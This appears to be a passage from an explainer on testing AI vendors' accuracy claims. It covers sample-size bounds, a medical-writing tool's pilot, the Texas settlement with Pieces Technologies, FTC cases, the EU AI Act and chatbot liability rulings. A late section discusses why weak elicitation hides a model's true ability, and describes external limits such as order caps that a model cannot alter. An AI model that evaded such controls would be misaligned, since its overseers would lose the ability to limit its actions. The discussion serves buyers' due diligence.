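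| Error rate the vendor claims to be below | Outputs to check if none is wrong | Outputs to check if one is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | about 60 | about 95 |
| 1% | about 300 | about 470 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | about 470,000 |

The rule assumes that the vendor reports every test. A system that is wrong 2% of the time has a 22% chance of answering 75 questions without an error. If the vendor runs four such tests, the chance that at least one has no errors is about 63%. A buyer should ask how many tests the vendor ran, or look for a test whose plan was published in advance, as the Stanford researchers did before they tested legal research tools.

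### Zero errors in 75 questions

AINGENS (2026), which sells software to medical writers, announced that a test of its product MACg found "zero hallucinations". The company uploaded five published medical papers and asked 15 questions about each, such as how many patients took part and how large the effect was. One reviewer with a pharmacy doctorate compared the 75 answers with the papers and found no errors. MACg also did not make up numbers that were missing from the papers.

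By the 3/*n* rule, the true error rate could still be as high as 4%. At that rate, someone who asked 75 questions a day would average three wrong answers.

The real bound is higher because AINGENS asked 15 questions about each of only five papers. Suppose one paper in ten has a table layout that the software misreads. The chance that none of the five papers has this layout is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the test would probably miss the problem, however many questions AINGENS asked about each paper. In the extreme case, where the software gets all 15 answers about a paper right or all 15 wrong, the test amounts to five independent trials and the exact bound is 45%. For the same effort, AINGENS could have learned more about how MACg handles new papers by asking one question about each of 75 papers.

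Relying on one reviewer adds some uncertainty too. If the reviewer noticed only 80% of errors, the 4% bound would rise to 5%.

AINGENS acknowledges most of this. It describes the test as a pilot with one reviewer and no attempt to trick the system, keeps human experts responsible for the final review, and plans larger tests with several independent reviewers and harder questions. The result is encouraging for a tool that extracts data from papers the user supplies. But 75 questions about five papers can't prove that the tool works, although the company's founder, Ome Ogbru, said "Our test proves that it works".

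### Errors per claim and errors per document

An error rate also depends on the unit being counted. Suppose a vendor truthfully advertises that 99.9% of the claims its system writes are correct. If errors are independent, a report with 50 such claims has about a 95% chance (0.999⁵⁰) of being free of errors, so about one report in 20 contains an error. A hospital that produces 200 such reports a day would get about ten with errors.

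If each report contains about 50 claims, the system can make at most one error in about 5 million claims to keep faulty reports below 1 in 100,000. A vendor can therefore make the same product look 50 times more reliable by giving the error rate per claim instead of per report. If errors tend to occur together, the difference is smaller.

The severity of errors also matters. A system might write a wrong date in one report out of 50 and a wrong drug dose in one out of 10,000. Both figures are useful, but a vendor who advertises only the second should say that it excludes wrong dates.

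### Pieces Technologies and "<1 per 100,000"

Pieces Technologies sold hospitals software that uses generative AI to summarise patients' condition and treatment. Its advertising put the rate of "critical" hallucinations below 0.001% and that of "severe" ones below 1 in 100,000, which is the same figure, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The company classified severity itself, so neither rate covers hallucinations that it considered less serious.

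In September 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces. At least four major Texas hospitals had been giving the company patient data in real time, according to the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024). Paxton alleged that the advertised rates were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals about the products' accuracy and safety. He relied on the state's general law against deceptive trade practices, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024).

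Pieces paid no penalty. It signed an assurance of voluntary compliance, a written promise that the state files with a court for approval. Quarles' *Texas Attorney General Obtains Settlement of Alleged False and Misleading Statements* describes the main terms, which last five years:

- If Pieces advertises a figure for the output of its generative AI, it must clearly state what the figure means and how it calculated it. Alternatively, it can hire an independent auditor to substantiate the claim.
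- It must not make misleading or unsubstantiated statements about accuracy, testing, monitoring or training data.
- It must disclose any financial arrangement with people who endorse its products.
- It must give current and future customers documentation on the intended use, the training data or models, the known limitations and the ways in which misuse could increase errors or cause harm.

WilmerHale, another law firm, instead describes the ban on misleading statements as permanent in *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims*. Healthcare Dive reports that Pieces must also tell its directors and employees about the order and submit to monitoring, but after a year it can ask for the settlement to end early.

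Pieces denied wrongdoing and said it had reported its hallucination rate accurately. In a statement quoted in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), it accused Paxton of misrepresenting the agreement, which it argued does not mention the safety of its products, and said there was no evidence of risk to the public. It also pointed out that the industry had no standard way to classify hallucinations in summaries of hospital care. Smarter Technologies has since bought the company, according to Dallas Innovates' *Dallas’ Smarter Technologies Acquires Irving-Based Pieces, Launches ‘SmarterNotes’ Clinical AI Solution*.

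The settlement does not establish whether the advertised rates were true. Paxton's announcement gave no alternative rate, and the case ended without a trial. To support a rate below 1 in 100,000 summaries, someone would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucination. Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million, enough for such a check. But if a doctor took five minutes to compare each summary with the patient's record, the check would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work.

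Pieces told Healthcare Dive that it used software for most of this work. Its system picked summaries at random, and a second AI compared them with the medical records and flagged those that might contain a severe hallucination. A physician then reviewed the flagged summaries and corrected any errors.

This is a sensible way to check large numbers of summaries, but the physician sees only what the second AI flags. If that AI misses half of all severe hallucinations, the true rate is twice the measured one, and if it misses nine in ten, the true rate is ten times the measured one. A buyer could ask the vendor to insert severe errors into 300 summaries and see how many the second AI flags. If it flags all 300, its miss rate for errors of that kind is at most about 1%. Natural errors may be harder to notice than inserted ones, so physicians should also read some unflagged summaries.

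A hospital can ask for such information before an attorney general requires it. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas Are on AI* suggests that businesses use the settlement's terms as questions when they assess a vendor's generative AI.

### US law on accuracy claims

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applies a similar standard when it acts against deceptive business practices. Its clearest case on an accuracy figure concerns Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose text.

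The FTC alleged that Workado had trained or fine-tuned the underlying model to classify only academic writing, but sold the tool for blog posts and other everyday text. Asking the second question, which inputs the claim covers, could have exposed this problem without new testing.

The FTC finalized its order against Workado in August 2025. Workado may not advertise the effectiveness of its detection tools unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim. It must also keep that evidence, notify customers and file compliance reports. Each violation of a final order can cost up to $53,088.

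Two other companies settled with the FTC over unsupported comparisons, according to Everything PR News' *What Is Operation AI Comply?* (2026). DoNotPay advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing it against the work of human lawyers, and agreed to pay $193,000. Evolv, which makes AI weapons scanners, paid nothing and admitted no wrongdoing, but had to let some schools cancel their contracts.

The current US administration has narrowed the FTC's approach without abandoning these cases. In *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, DiResta (2026) explains that in July 2025 the White House told the agency to review earlier orders that might burden AI innovation. That December, the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, concluding that possible misuse by customers did not make the tool itself illegal. But it continued to pursue companies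 for claims about their own products. In 2026 it settled with Air AI, which it had accused of making unsupported claims about performance and earnings.

In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement on accuracy in AI systems. According to DiResta, an incorrect output alone does not necessarily break the law, but a company may deceive customers if it misrepresents how likely incorrect outputs are. Under this reading, a vendor that truthfully reports its chatbot's error rate is at less legal risk than one that falsely promises perfection, even if the second vendor's chatbot is more accurate. The public could comment until 31 July, and the FTC has not said when it might adopt a final version, according to PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI’s Honesty Problem*.

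These rules also protect business customers. *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026) notes that many recent FTC cases concern claims made to other businesses, and that companies need the same evidence for these claims as for claims to consumers. It also reports that the US advertising industry's self-regulatory body has criticised demonstrations that imply better performance than the product can consistently deliver. A buyer should therefore give a demonstration little weight unless the buyer chose the questions.

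### The EU's duty to declare accuracy

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, to be accurate enough for their purpose. Their makers must declare the accuracy level and the metric in the instructions for use. The article sets no minimum percentage that applies to all systems.

These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules on high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Until then, a European buyer who wants an accuracy figure will often have to ask for it in the contract. An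 ordinary customer service chatbot will usually fall outside the high-risk category even after those dates.

### Who pays for a false answer

Regulators can stop an advertisement, but this doesn't necessarily compensate a customer who relied on a false answer. A company that puts a chatbot on its website may itself have to pay for the chatbot's errors. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about discounts for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not responsible for what the chatbot said.

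A developer that clearly warns users about errors may have a better defence. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a court in Georgia ruled against a radio host who sued after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. The court noted that ChatGPT warned users about errors and that the journalist had not believed the statement. This was a defamation case in one US state, so it does not settle what a vendor owes a paying customer after promising accuracy.

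The contract matters because a refund may not cover the loss from errors. Suppose a company pays a vendor $20,000 a year to process 10,000 documents, and each error costs the company $2,000. At the promised error rate of 0.1%, the company would expect 10 errors, costing $20,000. At a true rate of 1%, it would expect 100 errors, costing $200,000, and a refund of the whole fee would cover only a tenth of that. The contract should also specify who counts the errors and how, because otherwise the vendor can dispute every one.

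### Why a limit on ability is harder to support

A tester can estimate a system's error rate by counting the errors in a sample of ordinary use. Such a sample does not reveal the limit of the system's ability, which is the best result that anyone could get from it.

Repeated failures are weak evidence of a capability cap. Suppose a model tries 300 times to find a security flaw in a program and fails every time. By the 3/*n* rule, we can be 95% confident that its success rate with those prompts and tools is at most about 1%. At a 1% success rate, an attacker who made 500 independent attempts would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. A 1% rate might therefore be acceptable for errors but could be far too high for a dangerous ability.

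Weak testing of ability is also hard to detect afterwards. A reviewer can reread the outputs and find false statements the vendor missed. But if the vendor tested the model's ability with poor prompts, the outputs contain only failures, and the reviewer cannot tell from them whether better prompts would have worked.

The vendor would also have to compare the system with the best humans at every task, and it could not recruit them all.

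A narrower claim is possible, such as "this version solves fewer of these 200 security tasks than professional testers do". To support it, the vendor should:

- Let an outside group choose the tasks in advance and keep them secret.
- Give the professionals the time and tools they use at work.
- Pay a separate team to raise the system's score as far as it can, with every tool and method of further training that a customer could use.
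- Repeat the test when the system changes or someone discovers a better way to use it.

Suppose the system solves 40 of the 200 tasks and the professionals solve 120. Chance alone is unlikely to explain this gap, since the 95% upper bound on the system's success rate is about 25%, well below the professionals' 60%. But if better elicitation tripled the system's score, as two settings did for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, the system would match the professionals. The outside team's effort to raise the score therefore matters more here than the number of tasks.

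Vendors can sometimes give a stronger guarantee about what a system is allowed to do than about what it is able to do. A company might let an AI system place orders, for example, but have separate software reject any order above $500 unless a manager approves it. This works however capable the model is, as long as the model can't change the software or use the manager's account. The company would also need a daily limit, because the model could otherwise split a $5,000 purchase into ten orders.

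### An offline model that "cannot hallucinate or outgrow its design"

Suppose a vendor offers a clinic a program that writes referral letters from patients' records. The vendor claims, "Our model runs offline, so it cannot hallucinate or outgrow its design."

The clinic first needs definitions. It could define a hallucination as any statement in a letter that the patient's record does not support. "Outgrow its design" is harder to define. The vendor might mean that the weights will not change, that nobody will find new uses for the model, or that it will never write better letters than a doctor, which is a limit the clinic might not want.

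A claim that the system "cannot" hallucinate covers every record the clinic might supply, including bad scans, records with two conflicting drug doses and notes in another language. The vendor may have tested only tidy records in English.

The claim as worded fails the third question, because neither promise follows from disconnecting the computer. A disconnected model can still add an unsupported sentence to a letter. Disconnection does stop the vendor from changing the weights over the internet, but someone could still install new ones from a memory stick. Even with the original weights, a staff member might discover that the model can also write software.

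The clinic may still want the program, because running it offline helps keep records private. It could then ask for a test in which two clinicians who don't work for the vendor each check 300 letters, all about different patients. At five minutes per letter, this would take each of them 25 hours. If neither finds an unsupported statement, the error rate is at most about 1% of letters. A clinic that sends 100 letters a day could still send one faulty letter a day, so a doctor should read each letter before it goes out. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take each clinician 3,000 letters and 250 hours.

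The test result would apply only to the version the clinicians tested. To detect changes, the clinic can record a cryptographic hash of each file, including the weights, any adapters and the system prompt. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it almost certainly changes if the file changes. If a hash changes, the clinic should repeat the test. A change in the records, such as one caused by a new scanner, would also be a reason to repeat it, although the hashes would stay the same.

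Finally, the contract could require the vendor to pay for correcting faulty letters, and let the clinic cancel if more than an agreed number turn up in a monthly check.

The vendor could then replace its claim with two that it can support: "Outside clinicians checked 300 letters from version 2.1 and found no unsupported statements" and "The program will not start if anyone has changed its files." The second could be a guarantee by construction if the program checks its files' hashes each time it starts and nobody can disable that check. This check would keep the tested version in place but would not limit what that version can do.
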